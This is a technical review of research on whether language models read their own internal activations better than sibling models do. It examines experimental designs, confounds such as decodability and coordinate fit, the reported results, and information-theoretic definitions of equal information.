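# Equating information content when comparing how well a model reads its own and a sibling's activations

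## What is compared when a model reads its own and a sibling's activations?

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long vector of numbers, which it revises layer by layer until it can predict what comes next. These vectors are its activations. They hold much of what the model has computed about the text so far, in a form that no person can read. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to put activations into words by feeding them to a language model, often a copy of the one that produced them, and asking what they encode. In some of these experiments, models do better when the activations are their own. This may be because a model has special access to itself, but it could also have more ordinary causes. The most obvious is that the answers were easier to extract from one model's activations than from the other's, in which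 case any competent outside reader would have found the same difference.

### Activations and probes

An activation here is the vector at one layer and one token position in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this stream as a shared channel that the model's components read from and write to. Attention heads move information between token positions, and small feed-forward networks work on each position separately. The vector at layer 15 is therefore the token's initial vector plus the outputs of the first fifteen layers at that position. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that appears often in this literature, the vector has 4,096 entries.

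To test whether an activation contains a particular fact, researchers usually start with a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activation as its input. They run the model on a large set of labelled texts, store the activation *h* for each, and fit a weight matrix *W* and an offset *b* so that *g*(*Wh* + *b*) predicts the label, where *g* only converts scores into probabilities. Accuracy on new texts then measures the property's decodability, which is how well this class of probe, trained this way, predicts the property from the activation. Barez and colleagues warn against inferring more than that from the accuracy. A property can be highly decodable and still have no effect on the model's later output, because later layers never use it.

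A probe assigns one of a fixed set of labels to answer a single question, so each new question needs a new probe. A language model is appealing because it can be asked any question, but its extensive prior knowledge is a drawback.

### Getting an activation into a reader

The source is the model that produced the activation, and the reader is the model that receives the activation and reports what it encodes. Papers also call the source the target, subject or donor, and the reader the explainer, decoder or verbalizer.

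The simplest way to connect the source and the reader requires no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run the source on a text and copy one activation, such as the one for the word "CEO". They then run the reader on a different prompt designed to draw the content out, such as a string of repetitions (cat→cat; 135→135; hello→hello) that ends in a question mark. At a chosen layer, they replace the reader's own vector at the question mark with the copied one and let the computation continue. If the reading works, the reader continues the pattern with "CEO". When reader and source are the same model, the copied vector can be inserted unchanged. Otherwise, it may first have to be transformed by an alignment map, a learned function (usually linear or affine) that maps one model's activations into the other's activation space.

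The reading model receives information about the original text only through the patched vector. As Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out, it can still add information that the vector didn't contain. If a vector for France is patched in at the X in "The capital of X is", the model may output "Paris" whether or not the vector encoded it.

SelfIE, a method from the same year, also patches activations into a copy of the model that has had no extra training and asks for a description. Its output is sensitive to the scale of the inserted vector. When Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, they inserted each vector at five magnitudes, from its original length to fifty times that, and kept the best answer.

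Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, attribute such brittleness to a mismatch between vectors from the middle of a network and those the early layers normally receive. To address this, they train the reader. They give the source an instruction and a question, such as to imagine being a pirate and say what colour the sky is, and record its activations at layer 15. They insert these into layer 0 of a copy of the source, add a question about them ("How will the assistant speak?"), and fine-tune the copy to produce the right answer ("Like a pirate"). The training set has 16,732 such items. In some of them, the researchers withhold the activations of the instruction itself, because the reader could otherwise simply recover the instruction's words from them. The activations of the source's question still contain some information about the pirate instruction, since attention has moved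 it there.

Activation Oracles extend the recipe to a wider mix of training tasks, including yes/no questions about a text and guessing the words before or after the token that supplied the vector. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a copy of the source model, fine-tuned with LoRA (which trains a small number of added weights), that receives activations at reserved placeholder positions in its prompt, one vector per source token. The paper distinguishes between whether an activation contains a concept and whether the oracle can turn that concept into the intended answer. A researcher cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the activation lacked the concept or the oracle failed to use it.

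The phrase "its own activations" is slightly loose for a trained reader, because fine-tuning has changed the reader but not the source. Li, Guo and colleagues concede that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, but they use the term anyway, reasoning that people want explanations of the original model. Here, reader and source count as the same model if the reader started from the source's weights.

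### Holding the reader fixed, or the source

A sibling is a model closely related to another: a different checkpoint, fine-tune, version or size from the same family. The self-advantage is the amount by which reading is more accurate when reader and source are the same model. But more accurate than what? Let A and B be siblings, and write *a*(*r*, *s*) for the accuracy of reader *r* on activations from source *s*. Then there are two candidates:

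- with the reader fixed, *a*(A, A) − *a*(A, B)
- with the source fixed, *a*(A, A) − *a*(B, A)

In the reader-fixed design, model A reads its own activations and then those of its sibling B. A's strengths and weaknesses as a reader are present in both arms, but the activations differ, and B's may contain less of the information needed to answer the question. Auditors do something similar when they train an oracle on a model's activations and then apply it to a fine-tuned version of that model.

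In the source-fixed design, A and B both read A's activations, so they receive the same information and only the readers differ. Li, Guo and colleagues use this design. In their work on describing internal features, they train five models to read Llama-3.1-8B's activations: Llama-3.1-8B, the older Llama-3-8B, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and Qwen3-8B, which comes from a different family. They hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain those same computations.

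The self-advantage can change sign depending on whether the reader or the source is held fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A scores 80% on its own activations and 70% on model B's, while B scores 85% on A's. A's self-advantage is then plus 10 points with the reader fixed and minus 5 with the source fixed. A reported self-advantage is hard to interpret without knowing which was fixed. A crossed design, in which each model reads both its own activations and the other's, avoids having to choose.

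### What can open a gap

Each design is exposed to a different set of causes.

| Possible cause | Reader fixed | Source fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The property is easier to decode from one source | Yes | No, the vectors are identical |
| One reader is better at the task in general | No, one reader does both | Yes |
| The source's coordinates fit one pairing better | Yes | Yes |
| The reader answers from prior knowledge | If the right answer depends on the source | Yes |
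| The model has special access to itself | Yes | Yes |

Decodability is the main confound when the reader is fixed. In an invented example, a linear probe recovers a yes/no property, true of half the texts, with 90% accuracy from A's activations and 75% from B's. A reader with no special access to either model gives the probe's answer, except that it gives the opposite answer at random one time in ten. It will be right 82% of the time on A (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 70% of the time on B (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), a 12-point gap that involves no introspection. If the reader is A, this looks like a self-advantage, whereas if the reader is B, it seems to read its sibling better than itself. The size of the gap depends on the reader's error rate, but any such reader that does better than chance will show one. A sufficiently capable language model might avoid this pattern by extracting what the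 linear probe missed in B, but it would be unwise to assume that it does.

When the source is fixed, the corresponding worry is that the readers differ in general skill. A sibling that is poor at answering questions about vectors will lose to A on A's activations, but it would also have lost on its own activations. Li, Guo and colleagues partly address this worry. They found that Llama-3.1-70B, though far more capable than the 8B source model, was much worse than it at describing whole activations. A lack of general ability is therefore unlikely to explain that gap, and a poor fit between the two models' coordinates is a more likely explanation.

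A reader can do worse on a sibling's activations because the two models use different coordinates, even if the activations hold the same information. Suppose we multiply every vector in a model's residual stream by the same rotation and adjust the weights that read from and write to the stream to match. The model's outputs stay the same because, as Barez and colleagues explain, nothing in the residual stream singles out particular axes. A probe fitted afresh to the rotated vectors does as well as before, but a reader adapted to the old vectors can't interpret the new ones. A reader-fixed experiment would therefore show a large self-advantage, even though the original and rotated models behave identically and hold the same information. Real siblings are a less extreme case. A fine-tune starts from its parent's weights and tends to keep its parent's coordinates, whereas there is no reason to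 expect models trained from separate random starts to share any.

Li, Guo and colleagues provide direct evidence that fit matters. The 70B model's vectors have more dimensions than the 8B model's, so the team had to put a linear map between them. They compared a map that started out random with one they had first trained to bring the two models' activations close together, keeping the reader, the source and the vectors otherwise the same. Training the map first raised the score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8, on a scale where 100 means the reader's description perfectly predicts where the vector is active.

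When the reader and the activations come from different model families, the fit between them can fail completely. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained Ministral-8B to read activations from Llama-3.1-8B. One task was to name the currency of the country in the text. Llama scored 0.79 on its own activations. Ministral scored 0.00 on the same activations, but 0.85 when given the text itself. Ministral therefore had the currencies in its weights, and Llama's score suggests that the activations encoded the countries.

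Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, conclude that a self-reading advantage follows from the architecture, because a model works in its own representational space by construction and a different model needs extra alignment. This plausibly explains why the gap tends to favour the model itself, but not how large the gap should be. An experiment can test whether alignment accounts for all of it. Training can also contribute to the gap, since a reader trained on thousands of model A's vectors and none of model B's will read A's more easily, even if the reader is neither A nor B.

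A reader can also answer correctly by guessing, without using the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama model the text and the question but no activations, and it averaged 0.64 across six kinds of factual question, the same as the trained reader that used activations. Accuracy on questions like these is weak evidence of what the reader extracted. If the reader, questions and right answers are the same in both arms, guessing helps equally in each and can't produce a gap by itself. But guessing can produce a gap when the right answer is whatever the source model believes, because a reader that ignores the activations and reports its own beliefs will seem to read its own activations much better than its sibling's.

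The remaining candidate is special access, usually called "privileged access", a term with at least three meanings. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information privileged if getting it requires looking inside the model rather than prompting it. Singh and colleagues require that the information not be recoverable from the input alone. Under both definitions, a sibling or even a linear probe could obtain privileged information about A. Li, Guo and colleagues use a comparative meaning, in which A gets more out of A's activations than another reader does. Only this meaning concerns the self-advantage, and the advantage counts as special access only if the other reader is as skilled as A and as well aligned with the vectors.

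Equating information is meant to rule out the first row of the table. Before any reader sees the activations, the experimenter selects or adjusts the two sets so that the property is equally decodable from both. The definition of "equally decodable" has to name the class of probes and how they were trained. Suppose the probe now scores 85% on both A and B. If A's advantage in reading itself disappears, the difference in decodability was probably producing it. If 8 points remain, a difference in decodability, as measured by those probes, can't explain them, and neither can general skill, since A did all the reading. Poor coordinate fit could still explain them, and so could guessing wherever the right answers differ between the models. When the source is fixed, both readers get the same vectors, so there is no decodability to equate and the experimenter has to match the readers instead.

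## How large are the reported self-advantages, and was information held equal?

Reported self-advantages range from almost 30 points on a 100-point scale to zero, and a few are negative. Most come from source-fixed experiments, in which information is equal by construction. The same papers also report one reader's scores on two different sources. Comparing those scores requires equating the information in the sources, but the papers don't show whether the answers were equally decodable from both.

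### Describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B

The largest gap comes from the feature-description experiment by Li, Guo and colleagues, in which five models learn to read Llama-3.1-8B. The training vectors are directions found by a sparse autoencoder, rather than whole activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into a very large set of directions, each tending to respond to one kind of content, such as city names. Each direction comes with a short published description of the texts that activate it, and the models learn to produce that description from the vector.

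The team then tests the readers on 1,550 directions held out of training, on whole activations from ordinary web text, and on differences between activations from pairs of nearly identical prompts. For the held-out directions, a language model grades each description against the published one. Whole activations and differences have no published description, so a simulator (another language model) uses the reader's description to predict where in a set of texts the vector should be active. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, multiplied by 100. The last column below gives the average dot product between the reader's activations and the source's on the same text, as a percentage.

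| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out directions | Whole activations | Activation differences | Similarity to source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained map | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 21.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random map | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 | – |
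| Lookup of the nearest training direction | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 | – |

On its own whole activations, Llama-3.1-8B scores 28.6 points higher than Qwen3-8B and 15.9 points higher than the 70B model, even when the 70B model has the better map. It leads Llama-3-8B by only 0.4 points, and each of those two scores has a standard error of 0.6. Llama-3-8B is slightly ahead on the other two tests. The paper's conclusion that models are better explained by themselves than by other models holds for distant models but not for the nearest one. Llama-3-8B has the same architecture and a very similar training history, and its activations point in almost the same direction as Llama-3.1-8B's. It seems to share whatever helps Llama-3.1-8B read its own activations.

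Decodability can't explain these gaps, because all the readers were given activations from the same source, but how well each reader's coordinates fit the source's can. Ranking the readers by similarity to the source gives the same order as ranking them by their results on whole activations, although there are only four models, and the less similar ones also differ from the source in size or family. The 70B model gives stronger evidence that fit matters, since pre-training its map closed 21 points of its 37-point gap with Llama-3.1-8B.

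Qwen3-8B did not have a pre-trained map; its projection started from random values. The paper lists it among the models that needed a projection because their vectors differ in length from the source's, but an appendix gives both Qwen and the source vectors of 4,096 entries, so the reason is unclear. Either way, the fair comparison for Qwen's 21.1 is the 70B model's 12.6, and how Qwen would do with a pre-trained map is unknown.

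The lookup in the last row finds the training direction with the largest dot product with the vector and returns that direction's description, without using a language model. On whole activations it beats Qwen3-8B and both versions of the 70B model, so the vectors held more information than those readers extracted. Untrained self-reading with SelfIE does better still, at 43.3, though that figure takes the best of five attempts.

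Qwen learned to read the kind of vector it was trained on. On held-out directions it trails the source by only 6 points, and by 4.5 on the simulator's score for the same directions, where the 70B model with the pre-trained map matches the source. Small gaps on this test call for some caution because the published descriptions are noisy. They scored 43.3 on the simulator, below the 45.1 for Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions. But this noise can hardly explain Qwen's collapse on whole activations. A whole activation mixes many directions, and a model reading its own coordinates has presumably handled such mixtures throughout pre-training, whereas Qwen had seen only single directions from Llama.

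The gap between the models also depends on the amount of training. With 1,024 directions per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, Llama-3.1-8B had already reached 71% of its final score on held-out directions, and Qwen had reached 35%. Those percentages correspond to scores of about 54 for Llama and 25 for Qwen, so a gap of roughly 30 points shrank to 6 with more examples. Li, Guo and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of privileged access. The same pattern would be expected if Qwen simply had to learn a foreign coordinate system from examples, and the curves can't distinguish between these explanations.

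Differences in general skill also remain a problem, and a smaller appendix experiment with Google's Gemma-2-9B as the source shows how large their effect can be. The model scored 43.5 on its own held-out directions, while its instruction-tuned sibling scored 57.1 on the same directions, a self-advantage of minus 13.7 points. The team attributes this to abilities gained from instruction tuning, which outweighed a slight loss of alignment. General skill also complicates the tie between Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B, the older model, could be a slightly better reader with a slightly worse fit, and a source-fixed design would show the same tie.

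Guessing is less of a worry in this task because the question is the same for every vector, apart from the layer number. A reader that ignored the vector would have almost nothing to go on. The experiment rules out decodability as an explanation for the gap and makes guessing an unlikely one, but it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from fit, general skill or special access.

### Predicting the effect of an intervention

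The same paper has a crossed design in which Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B each read both models. The task is to predict the effect of activation patching. The team runs the source, the model being read, on a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", followed by a short list of possible answers. They then run it again, replacing the activation at one token over a block of layers with the activation from a matching prompt about Rome. The reader receives the original prompt, the inserted vector and its location, and must predict whether the source's answer changes and what it will be. The table gives the percentage of predictions that were right on both counts.

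| Source | Source reads itself | Source reads itself, no activation | Other model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

With the source fixed, the self-advantage is 9.9 points for Qwen and 6.9 for Llama. With the reader fixed, it is 22.3 points for Qwen and −5.5 for Llama, meaning Llama predicts interventions on Qwen better than interventions on itself. The team built a separate set of test items from each source's behaviour, and Qwen's set may have been easier, so Llama probably isn't meaningfully worse at reading its own activations than Qwen's.

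A crossed design can remove that kind of difference. In the notation of the previous section, the average self-advantage is

½ [*a*(A, A) + *a*(B, B) − *a*(A, B) − *a*(B, A)]

which comes to 8.4 points here. Averaging the two source-fixed figures gives this number, and so does averaging the two reader-fixed ones. If a reader's general skill and a source's general difficulty each add a constant to the score, both cancel. So this is a fairly solid self-advantage, and neither a stronger reader nor an easier set of items accounts for it.

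However, more than half of each source-fixed advantage doesn't depend on reading an activation. Li, Guo and colleagues also trained each model to predict its own interventions without the inserted vector. Qwen lost 4.1 points and Llama lost 3.4, but both still beat the other model, which did have the vector. This is probably because the right answer is whatever the source would say, and a copy of the source can often guess that from the prompt alone. They don't report a score without the vector for a model predicting the other's interventions, so it remains unclear whether the vector helps a model more when it is the model's own.

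The paper's third task shows this more clearly, because the reader gets no activations. The source answers a multiple-choice question that contains a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the reader predicts how the answer would change without the hint. Qwen was right 83.4% of the time about itself and 56.7% about Llama. Llama was right 63.8% of the time about itself and 58.1% about Qwen. The average self-advantage is 16.2 points, almost twice the figure for activation patching. The two sources saw differently worded hints, which may have made one model's behaviour easier to predict, but a constant difference in difficulty cancels in the average. These models seem to predict their own behaviour better than each other's, but this result isn't evidence about how well they read activations.

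### Giving every reader an adapter

In the feature-description experiment, Llama-3.1-8B could use its own vectors directly, while the other models had to learn Llama's coordinates. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reduces this asymmetry by placing a trained adapter in front of every reader, including a model reading its own activations. The adapter is an alignment map, but it is much more complex than a linear projection, with about 241 million trainable parameters in the default version. It turns each activation into 64 "soft tokens", which are vectors the reader receives in place of words.

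The team first freezes the reader and trains only the adapter, so that the reader can reproduce the source's text (at most 64 tokens) from one activation. They then train the adapter and LoRA weights in the reader together on about 950,000 questions and answers about such texts. The reader receives the question and the soft tokens but never the text. Each combination of source and layer needs its own adapter.

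The test set has 1,500 questions: 700 about facts, 593 about matters such as topic or tone, and 207 about the gist. The main measure is BERTScore, which is higher when the word embeddings of an answer are more similar to those of a reference answer, so a paraphrase can score well. For the pair Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports three of the four scores that a crossed design needs.

| Source | Qwen3-4B reads | Llama-3.1-8B reads |
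|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.344 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.369 | 0.379 |

The self-advantage is +0.010 with Llama as the fixed source, but −0.025 with Qwen as the fixed reader, which reads Llama's activations better than its own. The sign depends on which model stays fixed, as in the previous section's invented example.

The positive figure is barely distinguishable from zero. In an appendix, the team reports a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the 1,500 questions and recomputes the difference between the two readers. The 95% interval for BERTScore runs from almost exactly zero to 0.020. On ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, the difference is 0.012, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.022. For Gemma-3-4B, the difference between self-reading and reading by Qwen3-4B is +0.004 on ROUGE-L and -0.004 on BERTScore, and both intervals include zero. The team concludes that self-reading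 and cross-reading are largely comparable. The intervals reflect only the choice of questions, and a new training run could shift the scores a little further.

Almost all of Llama's small advantage comes from the factual questions, where it scores 0.421 on its own activations and Qwen scores 0.402. On the other two kinds of question, their scores differ by 0.003 or less. Fit could explain this pattern because, as *Universal Activation Verbalizer* points out, small alignment errors should do more damage when the answer is a particular name or date than when it is a general topic. Special access to fine detail would explain the pattern equally well.

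The advantage of 0.010 can't be compared directly with the 29-point gap between Llama and Qwen in the feature-description task, because the tasks and measures differ. But the self-advantage nearly disappears when every reader gets a capable adapter and plenty of training on the kind of vector it will face, as one would expect if most of the earlier gap came from how well each reader fit the vectors it was given.

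This comparison doesn't control for the readers' general skill either. The team also trained Qwen readers of several sizes on Llama's activations, and their BERTScores were 0.323 (0.6 billion parameters), 0.369 (4 billion), 0.368 (8 billion) and 0.388 (14 billion). On the same vectors, Llama has a self-advantage over the 8-billion-parameter Qwen, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen reads Llama better than Llama reads itself.

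### Does Qwen really read Llama better than itself?

The −0.025 figure comes from a reader-fixed comparison, so it needs closer checking. Both sources use the same questions and roughly comparable layers (layer 27 of 32 for Llama and, as far as the appendix shows, layer 27 of 36 for Qwen). But the training differs because, according to the appendix, Qwen's result on its own activations comes from an older recipe with different learning rates and a much lower LoRA rank (16 instead of 64).

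In other runs in the paper, Qwen readers with the smaller LoRA scored between 0.351 and 0.357 on Llama's activations, compared with 0.369 for the default. Those runs also differ in adapter design, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the recipe accounts for half or more of the 0.025 gap. The remaining 0.007 to 0.013 is about as large as the uncertainty in the bootstrap comparisons.

The team's transfer experiments are a cleaner check. The team trained a Qwen reader on one source, froze its LoRA weights, and then trained only a new adapter for the other source. The reader's weights are therefore the same within each row of the following table.

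| LoRA weights of the Qwen3-4B reader come from training on | Reads Qwen3-4B | Reads Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B's activations | 0.344 | 0.346 |
| Llama-3.1-8B's activations | 0.347 | 0.369 |

The two sources tie when the reader's weights come from training on Qwen's own activations. With weights from training on Llama's activations, the reader scores 0.022 higher on Llama's, perhaps partly because those weights were fitted together with an adapter for Llama. But Qwen has no advantage on its own activations in either row, or over the other sources in the paper. With the default recipe, Qwen3-4B scored 0.354 on activations from Gemma-3-4B, 0.355 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.377 on Yi-1.5-34B, all higher than the 0.344 it scored on its own.

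The obvious explanation is that Llama's activations hold more of the text, or hold it in a form that is easier to extract. Llama has twice as many parameters as this Qwen model, and the source that was read best, Yi-1.5-34B, is also the largest. But size can't fully explain the results, because Llama-3.1-8B did better as a source than Gemma-3-12B. Testing whether the activations differ in this way would require fitting the same probes to each source's activations and comparing their accuracy, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* reports no such comparison.

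The paper does more to rule out guessing. In one ablation, the team kept the reader's LoRA weights but removed the adapter's output, so the reader received no activation. It still did well on questions about topic or tone, apparently because it had learned what their answers usually look like, but it did much worse on facts and gists. Correct factual answers therefore depend on the activation. Guessing also shouldn't favor either source in the reader-fixed comparison, since the reference answers are the same for both.

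In a related test, the researchers had two other language models grade 50 of Qwen's factual answers about its own activations against the original texts. The graders found 64% to 70% of the answers at least partly right about the topic, but only 24% to 30% at least partly right about the details. When readers miss most details, differences of a few thousandths in BERTScore between them are weak evidence for any claim about introspection.

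The paper's appendices don't include Llama's score on Qwen's activations, which is needed to compute the average self-advantage. If that score is *x*, the formula above gives (0.354 − *x*)/2, so the average is positive only if *x* is below 0.354. That is quite possible, since Qwen itself scores only 0.344 on those activations.

### How further training can reverse the sign

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, doesn't fill this gap either, but it does show how much a source-fixed self-advantage depends on the reader's training. The researchers retrained the earlier system on activations from layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B and had Qwen3-32B score the answers from 0 to 1. Llama scored 0.492 on its own activations, and Qwen3-4B scored 0.439 on the same activations. This is a clearer self-advantage than before, though the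 measure and test questions were different.

They then changed the reader's task to reconstructing the source's text from the activation without seeing any question, and had a separate model answer the questions from the reconstruction. After ordinary training on the original texts, Llama led Qwen by 0.458 to 0.389. Next, they trained the reader with direct preference optimization, which moves a model towards the better of two outputs and away from the worse. The reader produced eight reconstructions for each activation, and the team ranked them mainly by how well they supported correct answers. After one round, Llama's lead had narrowed, with scores of 0.511 and 0.472. After four rounds, Qwen led by 0.624 to 0.608.

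Both readers received vectors from the same layer of the same source throughout, and both went through the same procedure. A self-advantage of 0.069 became a disadvantage of 0.016 with no change in the information available. An outside reader could therefore close at least some of the original gap with training.

The final lead of 0.016 is less reliable than the shrinking of the gap. Qwen3-32B supplied most of the training reward and also the test scores, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to that judge. The judge also belongs to the same family as the winning reader. The reconstructions also became more repetitive. In 37% of Qwen's final outputs and 28% of Llama's, at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats.

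Zhao and colleagues found the same reversal with Mistral-Small-24B as the source. Mistral scored higher than Qwen3-4B after ordinary training (0.473 to 0.411), but Qwen scored higher after preference training (0.638 to 0.587). But the team picked the best layer for each reader, layer 39 for Mistral and layer 34 for Qwen, so the two readers received different vectors from the same source. This comparison therefore loses the main benefit of a source-fixed design.

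The follow-up also repeats the reader-fixed comparison, this time with the same training recipe for both sources. After ordinary training, Qwen3-4B averaged about 0.295 on its own activations and 0.389 on Llama's. After one round of preference training, it averaged about 0.37 and 0.47. Qwen again read Llama's activations better than its own, by a wider margin than in the first paper. The older recipe can't explain this gap, but the choice of layer might. Qwen's activations came from layer 27 and Llama's from layer 31, close to the end of the network, and the team found that later layers are generally easier to read. A probe fitted to both sets of vectors would show how much of the difference was present before a language model read them.

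## In what sense can two models' activations hold equal information?

In Shannon's sense, the activations of almost any two language models that have processed the same text hold the same amount of information. Fitting the same probe to Llama's and Qwen's activations would show which model's activations make an answer easier to extract, not which hold more information in Shannon's sense. To equate the information in a model's activations with that in its sibling's, a researcher needs a definition of information that depends on how hard the answer is to extract.

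### Why mutual information is the wrong quantity

Shannon's mutual information measures how much an activation *Z* reduces the uncertainty about a label *Y*:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *Z*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before the activation is known, and *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows the activation and can perform any computation on it. A yes/no property that is true of half the texts has an uncertainty of 1 bit, so an activation that determines whether the property is true carries 1 bit of information about it.

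Processing can destroy mutual information but can't create it. This is the data-processing inequality: for any function *c*, *I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *c*(*Z*)). Since a model computes its activation from the text *S* up to that point, the activation can't carry more about the label than the text does. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, observed that it can't carry less either if the encoding loses nothing. When no two texts produce the same activation, some function turns each activation back into its text, and applying the inequality to that function gives

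*I*(*Y*; *S*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *S*)

so all three terms are equal. Pimentel and colleagues were writing about BERT, an early language model from Google, and grammatical labels such as parts of speech, but the argument holds for any lossless encoding and any label. If models A and B both encode the text without loss, each carries exactly *I*(*Y*; *S*), however differently they store the answer.

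A's and B's activations can carry exactly the same amount of Shannon mutual information about a property even if a linear probe recovers it far more accurately from A's. The same is true when the property concerns A itself. For example, B's activations carry as much mutual information as A's about which answer A would give to a question, because that answer depends only on the text and perhaps on random sampling.

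Real models seem to meet the condition. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for current language models, different prompts almost surely produce different final-layer vectors at the last token. The proof assumes smooth components and randomly drawn initial weights, and it covers any finite number of training steps. Deliberately giving two words identical starting vectors, for example, can break the result. The researchers also compared the vectors from 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model they tested. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest vectors were 0.129 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth.

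Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that probes don't fail because information is missing, but extracting that information can take a lot of computation. Their algorithm recovers a prompt by running the source model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then moving to the next position. On a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts, taking about nine minutes on average. It also needs the activations at every position, whereas a reader that answers one question about one vector has only that vector and runs no such search. The last vector alone determines the prompt in principle, but they left an efficient way of inverting it to future work.

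*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. If each sentence is assigned its own integer, the integers have the same mutual information with every label as BERT's representations of the sentences, but almost no one could use the integers to predict the label.

Mutual information is also hard to measure. Pimentel and colleagues tried to approximate it by training 50 multi-layer probes for each estimate and keeping the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which assigns a word the same vector in every context and so, by their theory, can't carry more information than BERT about the word's part of speech. Yet the estimate was higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. They attribute such results to finite training data. The estimates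 therefore reflect what these probes could learn from the available data, and Pimentel and colleagues end by calling for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that makes the limits of the observer explicit. The researcher first chooses a class *V* of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. The usable information, or V-information, is the best loss the class can achieve without the activation minus the best loss it can achieve with it:

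*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*)

*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log₂ *f*[*z*](*y*)]

In the second line, *f*[*z*](*y*) is the probability that predictor *f* assigns to the correct label *y* when given activation *z*. The loss is 1 bit if that probability is one half and 0 if it is one. "Inf" means the lowest average loss that the class can reach or approach. *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that get no activation, which can usually do no better than output the label frequencies. Xu and colleagues require that predictors in the class be able to ignore their input. This guarantees that usable information is never negative, though an estimate from a finite sample can be.

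If *V* contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. With linear predictors and a fixed Gaussian error, it is the variance that a linear regression explains. For most other classes, the data-processing inequality fails. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the original, though an ordinary text classifier can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates a great deal of usable information without adding any mutual information. Each layer of a transformer can similarly make an answer easier for a simple predictor to extract, and how far two siblings have got with this may vary by layer.

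A limited class also makes estimation easier. Xu and colleagues bound the error of an estimate from *N* examples, and for typical classes the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. Richer classes need more examples for the same precision.

### An example with two bits

Let *a* = 1 if a restaurant review praises the food and *b* = 1 if it praises the service, and suppose the four combinations are equally common. The label is *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 when the review praises exactly one of the two. Model A's activation stores *a* and *b* as separate numbers, and model B's stores *a* XOR *b* directly. Each activation determines the label, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

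A logistic regression on A's activation predicts the label with probability σ(*w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c*), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Neither bit helps on its own, because reviews that praise the food are equally likely to praise or criticise the service. When all the weights are zero, the prediction is always one half and the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. The loss is convex, so no other weights give a lower loss. The loss is therefore 1 bit with or without the activation, so the usable information is zero.

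For B, let *z* be the stored XOR and let the prediction be σ(*w*(*z* − ½)). The loss is log₂(1 + e^(−*w*/2)), which is about 0.01 bits at *w* = 10 and approaches zero as *w* grows, but is never zero for finite *w*. The usable information is therefore 1 bit in the limit.

A probe with two hidden units removes the difference, since

*a* XOR *b* = max(0, *a* + *b*) − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The two units compute the two maxima, and a logistic output then gets 1 bit from A's activation, again in the limit, and the same from B's. Whether the two models' activations hold equal information therefore depends on whether the chosen class of probes includes this one.

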